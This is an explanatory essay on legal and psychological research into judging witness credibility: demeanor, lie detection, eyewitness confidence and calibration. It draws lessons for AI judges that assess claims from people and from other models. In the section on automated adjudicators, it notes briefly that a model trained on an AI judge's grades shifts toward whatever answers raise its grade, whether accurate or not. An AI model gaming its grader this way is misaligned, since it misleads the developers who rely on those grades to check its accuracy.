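# What research on witness credibility in court implies for automated adjudicators

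## How courts decide whom to believe, and what automated adjudicators do

A fact-finder is the person or body that decides what happened in a dispute. This is often a jury in a serious criminal trial and a single judge in most English civil cases. Elsewhere it may be an arbitrator or an asylum board. The facts at issue are often mundane. In a lecture published by the UK Supreme Court (2023), one of its Justices gave examples from trial work: how fast a driver was going, whether the signature on a will was genuine, and whether the cargo was already damaged when it was loaded.

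Documents and recordings now settle many factual questions in court. When they don't, the judge or jury must rely on witnesses and decide which of them to believe. Courts have developed rules for that decision, and psychologists have tested some of the assumptions behind it. Language models now make the same kind of decision about claims from people and from other models. The courts' experience, including their mistakes, is relevant to how far people should trust the models' decisions.

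### Four ways testimony can fail

In *Triangulating Hearsay*, the American legal scholar Laurence Tribe (1974) described the inferences behind relying on hearsay, meaning statements made outside court, and noted that the same inferences apply to any witness. Suppose a witness says that a traffic light was red. The fact-finder has to infer from her words what she believes, and then infer from her belief what color the light was. The first inference fails if she is lying (insincerity) or if the listener misunderstands her words (ambiguity). The second fails if she saw the light wrongly (faulty perception) or remembers it wrongly (erroneous memory).

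A well-known American case shows how the second step can fail while the first holds. In July 1984, a man broke into Jennifer Thompson's apartment in Burlington, North Carolina, and raped her at knifepoint, CBS News (2009) reported. The next year she told a jury that the man was Ronald Cotton. Her confident testimony was instrumental in his conviction, according to The Marshall Project's *Eyewitness Testimony Is Unreliable… Or Is It?* (2015), and he was sentenced to life plus 50 years. In prison Cotton met Bobby Poole, who looked so much like him that people confused the two, and Poole told another inmate that he had committed the rape. Cotton's lawyer had Poole brought to court for a second trial, where Thompson looked at both men and again named Cotton, the Toronto Star recounts. DNA tests cleared Cotton in 1995.

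Thompson testified sincerely and clearly, but her belief was wrong, and the error could have arisen at several points. Cotton was the only suspect who appeared in both the photo array and the live lineup, according to the Innocence Project's *New Slate Series on Eyewitness Misidentification*, and after her first identification the police told her that she "did great." She told PBS that his nose looked close to the one she remembered, and that an attitude she read as arrogant and smug played a big role in her choice. It is hard to say now which of these caused the mistake. Because she believed what she was saying, her manner on the witness stand may not have revealed any of them.

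Canadian courts use "credibility" for a witness's honesty and "reliability" for the accuracy of the testimony, which depends on how well the witness could observe, recall and recount the events (O'Connell, 2019, *Credibility v. Reliability (Part 2)*). A credible witness may therefore give unreliable evidence. Outside Canadian doctrine, credibility has a slightly wider meaning, covering how far people believe a witness or ought to. Reliability is how likely a statement is to be accurate, whether or not the witness is sincere. Calibration is the match between how confident a source is and how often it is right, so a well-calibrated witness who is 90% sure is right about nine times in ten. Thompson's jury could see how confident she was but had no way of knowing how well calibrated she was.

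### Demeanor in the rules of court

Lord Leggatt, a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, began his 2022 lecture *Would you believe it?* with an electronic poll of the audience, about 200 people at a conference on the financial side of family law. The poll asked whether a witness's demeanor "may offer important information" in judging if testimony is honest, and 85% answered yes. Leggatt then argued that they were wrong, though a good deal of law supports their view.

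Demeanor is how a witness looks, sounds and behaves while testifying. The English judge Lord Bingham defined it as everything that characterizes how a witness gives evidence but does not appear in the transcript, a definition that appears in the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Lyonel Manurewa Te Pou Taniwha v R* (2016).

American jury instructions invite jurors to consider a witness's demeanor. The Ninth Circuit's *6.9 Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), a model instruction for federal courts in the western states, lists "the witness's manner while testifying" among the factors jurors may consider, alongside memory, bias and contradiction by other evidence. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 107. Witnesses* (2023) has jurors consider how witnesses "look, act, and speak while testifying." North Carolina's instruction refers to "manner and appearance," as Welty points out in *Human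 Lie Detectors*. The Ninth Circuit's civil version, *1.14 Credibility of Witnesses*, recommends giving jurors such guidance at the start of a trial so that they know what to look for.

Appeal courts rely on demeanor differently, by deferring to the trial judge because he or she saw the witness. The leading American statement of this rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). A woman passed over for a city job in favor of a man testified that she was the only applicant the hiring committee had asked how a spouse felt about the job. A committee member, Auddie Boone, supported her account, but also mentioned that Boone herself had made a remark to the man about his new bride. The trial judge took the remark as a joke. The court of appeals, working from the transcript, took it as proof that he had been asked the question too. The Supreme Court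 sided with the trial judge, reasoning that nobody could tell from the transcript who was right, but that Boone's tone of voice might have settled it. When a judge has believed one of several witnesses whose stories are coherent, plausible and not contradicted by outside evidence, the finding "can virtually never be clear error," the American test for overturning it.

The Court set limits on this deference. A trial judge cannot shield a finding from review by calling it a matter of credibility if documents contradict the witness or the story makes no sense. The Court also gave reasons for deference that don't depend on demeanor: trial judges have practice at finding facts, and repeating their work takes a great deal of effort and adds little accuracy. Deference would therefore probably survive in some form even if demeanor turned out to be worthless as evidence. Canada takes a similar approach.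 In *R. v. Kruk* (2024), the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada restored two sexual assault convictions and held that, legal errors aside, an appeal court may disturb a finding on credibility or reliability only for "palpable and overriding error," meaning an obvious mistake that affected the outcome.

Courts also generally refuse expert help in deciding whom to believe. Denault (2020), in *Misconceptions About Nonverbal Cues to Deception*, quotes the Canadian Supreme Court's view that credibility is well within the experience of judges and juries, and the U.S. Supreme Court's view that "natural intelligence" and knowledge of people equip jurors to judge it. The main test case has been the polygraph, a machine that records bodily signs of stress. A 1990s U.S. Department of Justice manual, *262. Polygraphs*, advised prosecutors to argue that expert opinion on credibility "invades the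 jury's province," and in 1998 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a military rule against polygraph evidence in *United States v. Scheffer*. At least one federal appeals court, however, allows polygraph results when both sides agree to them before the test. Welty finds the overall position odd because North Carolina excluded the polygraph partly for being unreliable, yet still allows unaided human judgment, which appears far less reliable.

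Together, these rules leave a judge with very little feedback. Denault describes a British Columbia judge who in 2019 gave a witness's testimony little weight partly because the witness coughed, fidgeted and scratched his neck, behaviors that research has found useless as signs of lying. That judge wrote the reasons down, but judges in Canada need not mention such impressions at all, and appeal courts rarely revisit them, so a judge could misread fidgeting for a whole career without finding out.

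Leggatt objected that the value of demeanor is an empirical question, which precedent cannot settle. He reported that people in laboratory studies who judge honesty from demeanor are right about 54% of the time. His sharpest criticism concerned the treatment of witnesses who wear the niqab, a veil that covers all of the face but the eyes. In 2012 every member of the Canadian Supreme Court accepted that seeing a witness's face matters for judging her credibility, and the majority held that a court may order her to remove the veil when her evidence is important and her credibility is in dispute. The Chief Justice defended the premise as the accepted judicial view, backed by centuries of practice. Leggatt agreed that judges accepted it, but asked how they could restrict religious freedom on that basis without evidence that it is true. He added that the same reasoning would require courts to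 bar blind people from juries.

English judges still differ on how much weight to give a witness's demeanor. Leggatt described two Family Court judgments, given a few days apart in July 2022, each on whether a father had injured a baby. One judge directed herself that inferences from demeanor are unsafe, while the other seems to have given real weight to her impression that the father was "wholly believable."

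The New Zealand court in *Taniwha* came closer to Leggatt's position than most. It suggested that judges warn jurors, in their opening remarks, that watching witnesses is not a good way to assess the truth of what they say, that a confident and open witness may be lying, and that an honest one may be mistaken. It would not make the warning compulsory, partly because New Zealand's evidence statute rests on the assumption that fact-finders benefit from seeing witnesses in person, and partly because jurors might think the judge doubted a particular witness and discount good evidence. A warning can produce what researchers call a skepticism effect, where the fact-finder believes all witnesses less, including accurate ones, or a sensitivity effect, where the fact-finder gets better at telling accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones. Whether a given safeguard produces a sensitivity effect has to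 be tested.

The same judgment contains the best argument for watching a witness, which is that tone affects meaning. A witness who concedes that "it's possible" may mean that something is quite likely or that it is very unlikely, and the transcript will read the same either way. Boone's remark in *Anderson* posed the same problem. In Tribe's terms, demeanor helps with ambiguity here, but this doesn't show that it helps with insincerity. The New Zealand judges did leave some room for the latter. They thought that if a fraud defendant is crisp on other topics but turns evasive and long-winded on the hard questions, a jury may fairly wonder why.

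### Cross-examination, burden of proof and corroboration

Courts do not rest everything on the impression a witness makes. Three other safeguards matter for the comparison with machines.

In cross-examination, the opposing side questions a witness to test their testimony. *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials* describes the American system's attachment to it as a key means of finding the truth. According to Tribe, questions asked when a witness makes a statement could help expose problems at any of the four points where testimony can fail.

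The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact remains unproved. The standard of proof is how strongly that side must establish the fact, usually "more likely than not" in a civil case and "beyond reasonable doubt" in a criminal one. Fact-finders inevitably make some mistakes, and these rules determine who bears them. Criminal courts put most of the risk of error on the prosecution because they consider convicting an innocent person far worse than letting a guilty one go.

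Corroboration is support for a claim from a source independent of the witness who made it. It is meant to catch errors that no amount of observing or questioning that witness will reveal. In *Taniwha*, the corroboration came from text messages. The day after one alleged assault, the complainant wrote that she did not want it repeated, naming a specific detail, and the defendant replied that he would not do that.

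Common-law courts do not always require corroboration. In 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a robbery conviction that rested on the testimony of a former gang accomplice, as York University's *R v Stevenson* (2025) reports. The robbers had covered their faces, and the accomplice's testimony was the only evidence linking the accused to the crime, according to Law360 Canada's *PROCEDURE* (2024). Additional witnesses do not necessarily help either. At Cotton's second trial, another victim also identified him, although he was innocent. A second identification adds evidence only to the extent that it could have come out differently if the first was wrong.

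### Automated adjudicators

An automated adjudicator is an AI system that decides whether a disputed claim is true, or drafts such a decision. Drafting counts because a busy official may sign whatever the system produces. The main component is usually an AI judge, a language model that receives claims or arguments and returns a verdict or a score.

Some of these systems judge claims made by people. One setting is arbitration, where the American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, already has an AI arbitrator. Others are fact-checking, benefits decisions and asylum decisions. A benefits decision may depend on whether to believe a claimant's account of an illness, and in an asylum case there may be little evidence beyond the applicant's own story. The witnesses are people, as in court, so all four of Tribe's failures apply unchanged.

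Other AI judges assess claims made by models. Most commonly, a developer gives the judge a question and another model's answer, and asks for a grade. Developers may use the grades to rank competing models or to train a model, which then shifts toward whatever answers raise its grade, accurate or not. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and the judge, a person or a model, picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone can still tell which side has the better argument.

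Tribe's map fits these sources with some adjustment. A model that misreads a document has something like a perception failure, and one that repeats a falsehood from its training data has something like a memory failure. Insincerity is harder to place, because it requires a belief that the words contradict. In a footnote, Tribe considered a strict behaviorist who would ignore belief and ask only how often statements of a given kind are true. He doubted that this was a coherent way to think about human witnesses. It is at least practical with a model, because a developer can ask it thousands of questions with known answers and count how many it gets right.

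Unlike a juror, an AI judge usually reads testimony as text. By Bingham's definition, that removes demeanor entirely, so fidgeting and averted eyes cannot mislead the AI judge, but it also loses the tone that would explain "it's possible." The text still conveys some of a witness's confidence, because witnesses can put it into words, as in "I am absolutely certain." Anyone who reviews the decision can read exactly what the AI judge read, so the oldest argument for deferring to a trial judge, that the judge was present for the testimony, does not apply.

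An AI judge can also decide the same case many times. If it erred on 30% of cases and its errors on separate runs were independent, a majority vote over five runs would err on about 16%. But if a confident phrase misleads the model on every run, voting won't correct the error. Repetition is more useful as a test. An investigator can hold the facts fixed, rewrite a hesitant statement as a confident one, and see whether the verdict changes, which is impossible with the jury in a real trial.

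A juror and a witness are separate people with separate histories, but an AI judge and the model it judges may have learned from much the same text, or may be two copies of one model. If that text contains an error, the model may repeat it and the judge may accept the claim because it learned the same error. Their agreement is then weak corroboration, much as a witness cannot corroborate her own story by repeating it.

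## Lie-detection experiments on demeanor

In most trials nobody can check whether the jury believed the right witnesses, because there is no independent record of the truth. Psychologists avoid this problem by running experiments in which some people, called senders, lie or tell the truth, usually on instruction, and observers judge each statement. The experimenter knows which statements are lies, so can count the observers' mistakes.

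In a typical lie-detection experiment, about 40 observers each judge 16 short statements by 16 strangers, usually on video. Half the statements are lies, so guessing would score 50%. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) describes a more interactive experiment. Fifty-one volunteers filled in a survey of their opinions, for example on whether to ban smoking in all public places, and then sat in circles of five or six. On each turn, one of them picked up a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or be truthful, and argued for a false or real opinion for about 20 seconds while the others decided whether to believe it. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

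### How often observers are right

The 54% accuracy rate that Lord Leggatt quoted matches the average in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which was calculated from 206 documents covering 24,483 observers. The observers correctly identified 61% of truthful statements and 47% of lies. Results varied little between groups of observers. Fewer than one group in seven averaged above 60%, and the best reached 73%. Scores varied most where observers had made few judgments, so Bond and DePaulo think the high scores were most likely due to luck.

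They also report that, relative to how much observers differ from one another, the ability to tell lies from truths is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. So the ability is real, but a court needs to know how reliable a single judgment is.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here, the claim is that a witness is lying, and the evidence is an observer's verdict of "liar." Observers give that verdict to 47% of lies and 39% of truths, so the ratio is 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. Multiplying the initial odds that the witness is lying by this ratio gives the updated odds. A fact-finder who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, moves to 1.2 to 1, which is about 55%. Similarly, in the raw data where half the statements were lies, 55.8% of "lie" verdicts were right. A verdict of "honest" lowers the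 suspicion only from 50% to about 46%.

Twelve jurors watching the same witness are far from independent, because they all see the same behavior, such as frequent blinking. If their judgments were independent and all twelve thought she was lying, the probability that she was lying would rise from 50% to about 90%.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which experts and non-experts judged the same statements, and the experts were no more accurate. The experts in this literature included police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials and auditors. Comparisons across different studies suggest that experts are more inclined to call people liars, but those 19 studies did not confirm this.

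### Why observers do so badly

Research doesn't support the common belief that liars avoid eye contact. In a survey covering 58 countries, most respondents in 51 of them held this belief, according to Cash, Dianiska and Lane (2019), in *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*. DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues (2003), in *Cues to Deception*, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible signs of lying and found that many, including gaze, blinking and stumbling over words, had little or no connection with it. Liars were somewhat more tense on average, and raised vocal pitch was weakly related to lying, but a listener who has never met the witness doesn't know how high her voice normally is.

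Even the weak links between demeanor and lying may be overstated. *Lessons From Pinocchio*, which combines published data with computer simulations, attributes many of the larger effects to small studies and journals' preference for positive findings.

Observers may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because few valid signs exist. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, ran four meta-analyses to separate these explanations, and the results favored a shortage of valid signs. The warning suggested in *Taniwha*, that watching a witness is a poor way to judge truthfulness, might therefore stop jurors from relying on fidgeting, but it can't give them anything better to look for.

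### Watching, listening and reading

If demeanor helps, people who watch a witness should be better at telling whether she is lying than people who only read her words. In *Demeanor*, the American law professor Wellborn (1991) treated this as a testable premise of the law and reviewed the experiments then available.

In a 1968 experiment, observers judged interviews about whether a student had altered an exam paper before returning it for a new grade. Those who heard or read the interviews were right about 77% of the time, and those who watched them 58%. The result is hard to trust because the students were only acting. A 1979 experiment used real lies by criminal justice students, who thought their school would learn how well they had deceived people. When the students spoke about facts, observers who saw silent video did slightly worse than chance. Those who read the transcript were right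 62.5% of the time, about the same as the 64% for those who had color video with sound.

Bond and DePaulo later pooled 50 studies that varied the format. Observers were least accurate with silent video. They did better with transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound, which did not differ significantly from one another. Across the wider literature, accuracy with silent video averaged 50.5%, so a judgment based only on a sender's visible behavior has a likelihood ratio barely above 1. People seem to get most of the useful information from the words.

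The newest test comes from Bogaard, Fieweger and colleagues (2026), in *I Told You So!*. Fourteen people each described one bad experience that had happened to them and one that they had made up, and 246 participants judged eight of these accounts as video, audio or text. The researchers expected video to do worst. Format made no significant difference:

| Format | Truths identified | Lies identified | Average |
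|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 61% | 39% | 50% |
| Transcript | 59% | 39% | 49% |
| Video with sound | 58% | 37% | 47% |

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the participants could not tell lies from truths in any format. On a ten-point scale, they rated the lies as credible as the truths. An experiment has little chance of showing which format makes a task easier when nobody can do the task. The researchers also point out that the clips, which lasted about a minute and a half, may have been too short for visual distractions to do much harm.

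Wellborn concluded that transcripts are probably a better basis than live testimony for judging credibility. Later evidence supports only the weaker claim that seeing the witness adds little or nothing.

His legal proposals were modest. He would have kept live testimony, partly because people may find it harder to lie in public and in front of the person they accuse, and partly because the public might not accept trials without it. He would also have kept appeal courts' deference to trial judges, for reasons of cost and finality much like those in *Anderson*. But he argued that an appeal court should not uphold a finding that looks clearly wrong on the written record just because the judge may have seen something in the witness's manner. In civil cases he would have admitted earlier sworn testimony even when the witness could come to court, provided the other side had a proper chance to question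 her when she gave it. He also thought that a fact-finder should not reject the uncontradicted testimony of a disinterested witness on demeanor alone, though it could if the content gave reason for doubt.

### The habit of believing

Observers in these experiments judge about 56% of statements to be true, although usually only half are. Psychologists call this tendency truth bias. It largely explains why observers seem better at recognizing truths than lies, since someone who judged every statement true would get all the truths right and all the lies wrong.

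Outside the laboratory, it is sensible to believe people by default because, as Junger, Koning and colleagues (2023) point out in *In their own words*, most people tell the truth most of the time. If 5% of statements were lies, someone who believed every statement would be right 95% of the time. Someone who judged each statement as well as the average laboratory observer would be right only about 60% of the time, and about 94% of the people she called liars would be telling the truth.

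In court, it is harder to know how much to trust a witness at the outset. A fact-finder needs some idea of how common lying is in the kind of case at hand, but can't get it from the experiments, because the experimenter decided how many lies to include. An insurance office that sees many false claims, for example, has reason to start out more suspicious than one that sees few. When two witnesses contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but both may be sincere. Liars can also adapt, and Bond and DePaulo note that those who can choose where to lie should choose places where people are trusting.

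### What the words add

The content of a statement is somewhat more useful to a fact-finder than demeanor. Liars tend to include less detail and contradict themselves more, and Bogaard and colleagues describe these effects as moderate, compared with mostly weak ones for behavior. Methods that score a statement against a list of such features sometimes average around 70% correct. If that rate held equally for lies and truths, a verdict of "lie" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and would raise a 50% suspicion to 70%. That is a real improvement on 55% but still far from proof. Small studies and selective publication may also have inflated the accuracy estimate.

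Ordinary readers don't get this benefit just by reading the words. Bogaard and colleagues asked participants about 17 features of statements, 10 of which earlier research had linked to lying or honesty. As a group, the participants recognized only two of those 10, coherence and inconsistency. They took two others, spontaneous corrections and a disorderly telling, as signs of lying, though both are more common in true accounts. A witness who stops to say "no, wait, it was the Tuesday" may therefore lose credibility for something that is weak evidence of honesty. Participants with more accurate beliefs gave true accounts slightly higher credibility ratings, but they were no better at recognizing lies.

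Practice makes it even harder to judge a story by its content. Cash and colleagues showed people short clips of speakers describing simple actions, such as bouncing a ball. The speakers had performed or watched some of these actions but not others. When speakers had practiced a description, observers were more likely to believe it, whether it was true or false, and had more trouble telling which it was. Trial witnesses often rehearse with a lawyer, so a fluent account may reflect preparation more than honesty.

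The content of a statement is most useful when someone can check it. Junger and colleagues summarize a 2002 survey that asked people how they had discovered a lie told to them. Information from third parties accounted for 32% of the discoveries and physical evidence for 18%. People caught only about 15% of the lies immediately, and took more than a week to discover about 40%. The survey covered only lies that people eventually discovered, so it can't show how many were never discovered. But it suggests that laboratory experiments, in which people must judge strangers on the spot with nothing to look up, leave out the ways people usually catch liars.

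### Objections to the laboratory evidence

A witness who commits perjury at a murder trial has far more to fear than a volunteer competing for £50 in an experiment, and the fear might show. DePaulo and colleagues did find that signs of lying were more pronounced when speakers were motivated to succeed. In studies that varied motivation directly, observers also separated lies from truths slightly better when speakers had more reason to want to be believed. Across the whole literature, however, Bond and DePaulo found almost the same accuracy with motivated speakers (53.9%) as with unmotivated ones (53.4%). They also found that people who badly want to be believed look less honest whether or not they are lying. This is a serious problem for courts because innocent defendants have good reason to be nervous.

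Wright and colleagues respond to the objection that laboratory lies are trivial by noting that most everyday lies are too. This defends the experiments as studies of everyday lying but does little to help a court. They better answer the complaint that senders feel no guilt because the experimenter has permitted them to lie. One study found that observers were no more accurate with unauthorized lies, and a review of 11 studies found that smiling was the only sign of lying that permission affected, with people smiling more when they lied without it.

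Critics can also object that most of the volunteers are students. Bond and DePaulo answer that researchers have studied murderers' lies and deceit in criminal interrogations, and that detection rates for professionals and for high-stakes lies also stay within a few points of 50%. They are more worried that experimenters make everyone lie, including people who would rarely do so. Outside the laboratory, some people lie much more than others, and observers may be able to pick up on that, but instructed lying removes this information.

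Most experiments also lack questioning. Observers dealt directly with the sender in fewer than one group in ten, and those who did were more trusting but not clearly more accurate. However, ordinary conversation differs from cross-examination. Wellborn expected cross-examination to make demeanor less useful, because suspicious questioning makes honest people tense and observers then read the tension as deceit, a mistake psychologists call the Othello error. Even if he was right, questions can draw out contradictions, and some interview methods expose lies this way, but the contradictions would be just as visible in a transcript.

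The most serious gap in these experiments is the lack of other evidence. In a trial, a witness's manner might mean more once the fact-finder knows which of her answers conflict with the documents. Wellborn thought this unlikely, and one early experiment supports him. In a study published in 1924, William Marston presented a staged case with 12 witnesses live to two juries and as a transcript to two others. The juries that read the testimony reached more accurate and complete findings. Both live juries believed a dishonest witness who told an absurd story with great self-confidence. The experiment came closer to trial conditions than most later ones, but it used only four juries and one case.

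Longer exposure to a sender may help observers detect lies slightly better, since their accuracy rose from about 52% to 56% when they had seen the sender before. It is unclear whether two days of testimony would raise accuracy further or mainly make the fact-finder more confident. These experiments also do not test whether tone helps a listener understand a remark like Boone's, because they measure only whether observers recognized a lie.

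### A judge that sees only text

An AI judge that reads a transcript loses little that helped human observers detect lies. But it may still judge the words poorly, as people given the same transcripts usually do, so researchers have to test models separately. A model trained on human writing may also have picked up the common belief that people who correct themselves are lying.

If a clerk tidies a transcript or a lawyer drafts a witness's statement, false starts and corrections may disappear. These are among the few features that suggest an account is honest, so a verbatim record of unrehearsed answers would be better evidence for an AI judge than a polished statement.

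A good score on a test in which half the statements are lies doesn't show how an AI judge will perform in a benefits office where most claimants are honest. If 5% of claimants were lying, and the system caught 70% of the lies and correctly cleared 70% of the honest claimants, about 89% of the people it called liars would be honest.

A follow-up question can often make up for the loss of tone. If a phrase such as "it's possible" is unclear on the page, someone can ask the witness how likely she thinks it is.

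## Mock-trial experiments on confidence and delivery

Observers in a lie-detection experiment judge a stranger's statement with little other information. Jurors hear a witness as one part of a case, so psychologists also run mock-trial experiments, in which volunteers read or watch a short trial and give a verdict. The researchers randomly assign each volunteer one of several versions that differ in only one feature of the testimony, such as how sure the eyewitness claims to be. If conviction rates differ by more than chance would explain, that feature caused the difference.

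Mock-trial experiments cannot show whether jurors reach the right answer, because the witness follows a script and her identification is neither correct nor incorrect. Researchers instead test whether jurors respond to the circumstances that other experiments have linked to accurate identification.

### The ten-factor experiment

Cutler, Penrod and Stuve (1988), in *Juror Decision Making in Eyewitness Identification Cases*, showed 321 students a videotaped robbery trial that turned on an eyewitness. They varied ten things about the crime, the police procedure and the witness:

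- whether the robber wore a disguise, showed a weapon or used violence
- how long the witness waited before the lineup, and whether she had searched through mugshots first
- the instructions police gave her, the size of the lineup, how similar its members looked, and whether she heard their voices
- how confident she was

Earlier research had found that eight of these factors affect accuracy, but all eight had trivial effects on the students' judgments. Only the witness's confidence reliably changed how likely the students thought it was that the defendant was guilty and that the identification was correct.

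*Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking* (Penrod and Cutler, 1989) reports results for a larger group of 450, which included people eligible for jury service. The conviction rate was 37% when the witness said she was 80% confident and 51% when she said she was 100% confident. Participants' estimate of the chance that she had identified the right man rose less, from 60% to 67%. Students and eligible jurors gave her confidence about the same weight.

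Inattention doesn't explain the result. Participants generally recalled more than 90% of the details about the witnessing conditions, and the lawyers' closing arguments emphasized the factors the researchers had varied. The jurors knew that the robber had worn a disguise but did not treat it as a reason to doubt the identification. Only one other factor clearly mattered to experienced jurors, and it moved their verdicts in the wrong direction. A visible weapon tends to make identification less accurate, but 46% convicted when the robber's weapon was visible, compared with 30% when it was hidden.

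Jurors might have disregarded the disguise and the delay because they assumed the witness had already allowed for them when she said how sure she was. Counting them again would then be a mistake. To test this explanation, Penrod and Cutler also asked how likely an average person would be to make a correct identification in the same circumstances. The witness's own confidence should not affect that estimate, and it didn't, but the circumstances didn't affect it either.

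Penrod and Cutler argued that jurors gave confidence too much weight, since research at the time had found it only weakly linked to accuracy. Later work has found a stronger link when police record the witness's confidence immediately after a fair lineup, so jurors may be right to give confidence some weight, though their neglect of other factors is harder to defend.

Jurors sometimes do take poor witnessing conditions into account. Lebensfeld (2022), in *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses Are Poorly Calibrated*, describes three studies she ran with Laura Smalarz using short written crime stories. When the stories mentioned poor lighting, a long viewing distance or a drunk witness, readers trusted the identification less. Trust fell most for highly confident witnesses, who ended up about as credible as moderately confident ones. Bad lighting may be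 harder to overlook in a short story than in a trial, where it is one detail among many.

### How much confidence matters

Slane and Dodson (2022) pooled 35 studies of eyewitness confidence and mock jurors' decisions and found average effects between g = 0.21 and g = 0.36, where g is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If one juror heard a confident witness and another heard a hesitant witness in the same case, the first would be more convinced of guilt about 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence made no difference. If 40% of jurors would convict after hearing a hesitant witness, roughly 49% to 55% would convict after hearing a confident one. The gap that Penrod and Cutler found is within this range.

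An effect of this size could change the verdict in a close case but would rarely do so in a very weak one. Some older figures seem much larger, but they measure something different. According to *Eyewitness identification confidence*, a 1979 experiment found that how confident a witness seemed to jurors accounted for 50% of the variation in how accurate they thought she was, whereas Slane and Dodson's effects correspond to about 1% to 3%. The 1979 figure relates two of the jurors' own impressions, and a juror who believes a witness for some other reason may also remember her as confident. Only experiments that vary the witness's stated confidence can isolate its effect.

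### When a confident witness makes a mistake

A witness who says she is certain also risks losing more credibility if she turns out to be wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In their first experiment, 48 students read a transcript about a campus theft. The witness was either "absolutely" certain or openly uncertain, and in half of the versions he gave the wrong time for the thief's departure. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, reports that he was off by an hour and a half. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony contained no error, but less credible when it did.

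In the second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. One was sure of everything, and the other was sure of everything except what she had been doing earlier that day. Participants at first favored the more confident witness, but she lost her advantage when they learned that both had been wrong about their earlier activities. Jarrett reports that the less confident witness then came out ahead, while Lebensfeld describes the two as about equally credible.

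These results could mean only that people dislike confident witnesses who have made a mistake. Three of the same researchers, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, therefore added a witness who was unsure of a detail she had right and certain of one she had wrong. Readers' judgments depended on whether a witness doubted the details she had wrong rather than those she had right. In another experiment, a confident witness named the wrong passenger in a car, and her credibility fell. It recovered when readers learned that the passenger had an identical twin, because anyone would have made that mistake.

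The researchers' explanation is that listeners presume calibration. Without other information, listeners assume that a witness who sounds sure has good reason to be, and they drop this assumption once they have evidence of how well her confidence matches the facts. This would explain how jurors behaved in the ten-factor experiment, where they had no record of whether the witness was right about anything else.

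It can be reasonable to trust a witness's confidence at first and to trust it less after a confident error. Suppose that half of the witnesses who say they are certain are right 95% of the time and the other half 70%, and that a listener can't tell the two groups apart. The listener should expect a "certain" statement to be right 82.5% of the time. Witnesses in the less accurate group are six times as likely to make a confident error (30% against 5%). After one such error, the chance that the witness belongs to that group rises from 50% to about 86%, and the listener should expect the witness's next "certain" statement to be right about 74% of the time. The listener learns much less from an error by a witness who had said she was unsure.

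Discounting a witness's whole testimony because she was confidently wrong about one detail assumes that her confidence is equally reliable on every subject. This is doubtful if she misremembers her morning but had a clear view of the crash. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* (Helm and Chen, 2025) reports that researchers now think an inconsistency is weak evidence about the accuracy of the rest of the testimony. A lawyer could therefore damage an accurate witness by getting her to be certain about something trivial and then proving her wrong.

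Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested the same idea with rewards for accuracy. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs after hearing from an adviser, and more accurate estimates improved their chance of winning $100. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right or wrong on the first five photographs. Participants saw the correct weight after each of those five and rated confident but inaccurate advisers low on credibility. In a second study, feedback was either unavailable or cost money. Confident advisers then had more influence whether or not they were accurate, and participants were less interested in buying a confident adviser's record, which would have shown how accurate the adviser had been.

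People also need spare attention to use a witness's track record. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults found poorly calibrated witnesses less credible, but five- and six-year-olds did not. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, adults doing another mental task at the same time also sided with the witness who was always confident. Jurors following a dozen witnesses may have the same difficulty.

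Other experiments suggest that a record of past right and wrong answers is not quite enough to judge a speaker's credibility. In *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023), people forgave a confident speaker who was wrong but had strong evidence, and trusted a confident speaker less if she had been right by luck. Asking a witness how she knows therefore helps even when she has a record, and is often the only substitute for one, since most witnesses testify once and have no record of checked answers. An AI model that supplies claims every day can have such a record if someone checks the claims and gives the results to the judge.

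The presumption of calibration does not fully explain how people treat confident witnesses. Lebensfeld suspected that poor viewing conditions reduce trust most in highly confident witnesses because those witnesses then seem overconfident. Her experiment reproduced the drop in trust but did not support that explanation, possibly because participants did not take in the information she gave them about calibration.

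### Speech style, detail and sound

Witnesses also convey confidence without stating it. The anthropologist William O'Barr and his colleagues distinguished "powerless" speech, which is full of hedges ("sort of"), intensifiers ("very"), hesitations and a questioning tone, from "powerful" speech, which has few of them. In *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting* (Erickson et al., 1978), they had 152 undergraduates hear or read the same evidence in one style or the other. The students rated the witness more attractive and generally more credible in the powerful style, whether they heard the testimony or read it. A meta-analysis by Burrell and Koper (1998) also favored powerful speech.

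Irrelevant detail can have a similar effect. In *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom*, Bell and Loftus (1989) varied whether a witness recalled minor details, such as exactly which items someone bought in a shop. Mock jurors took the detail as a sign of good memory, and it affected their judgments of guilt even when it had nothing to do with the culprit. Helm and Chen also list lack of detail among the factors that have made eyewitnesses less believable in mock trials, but warn that detail can mislead.

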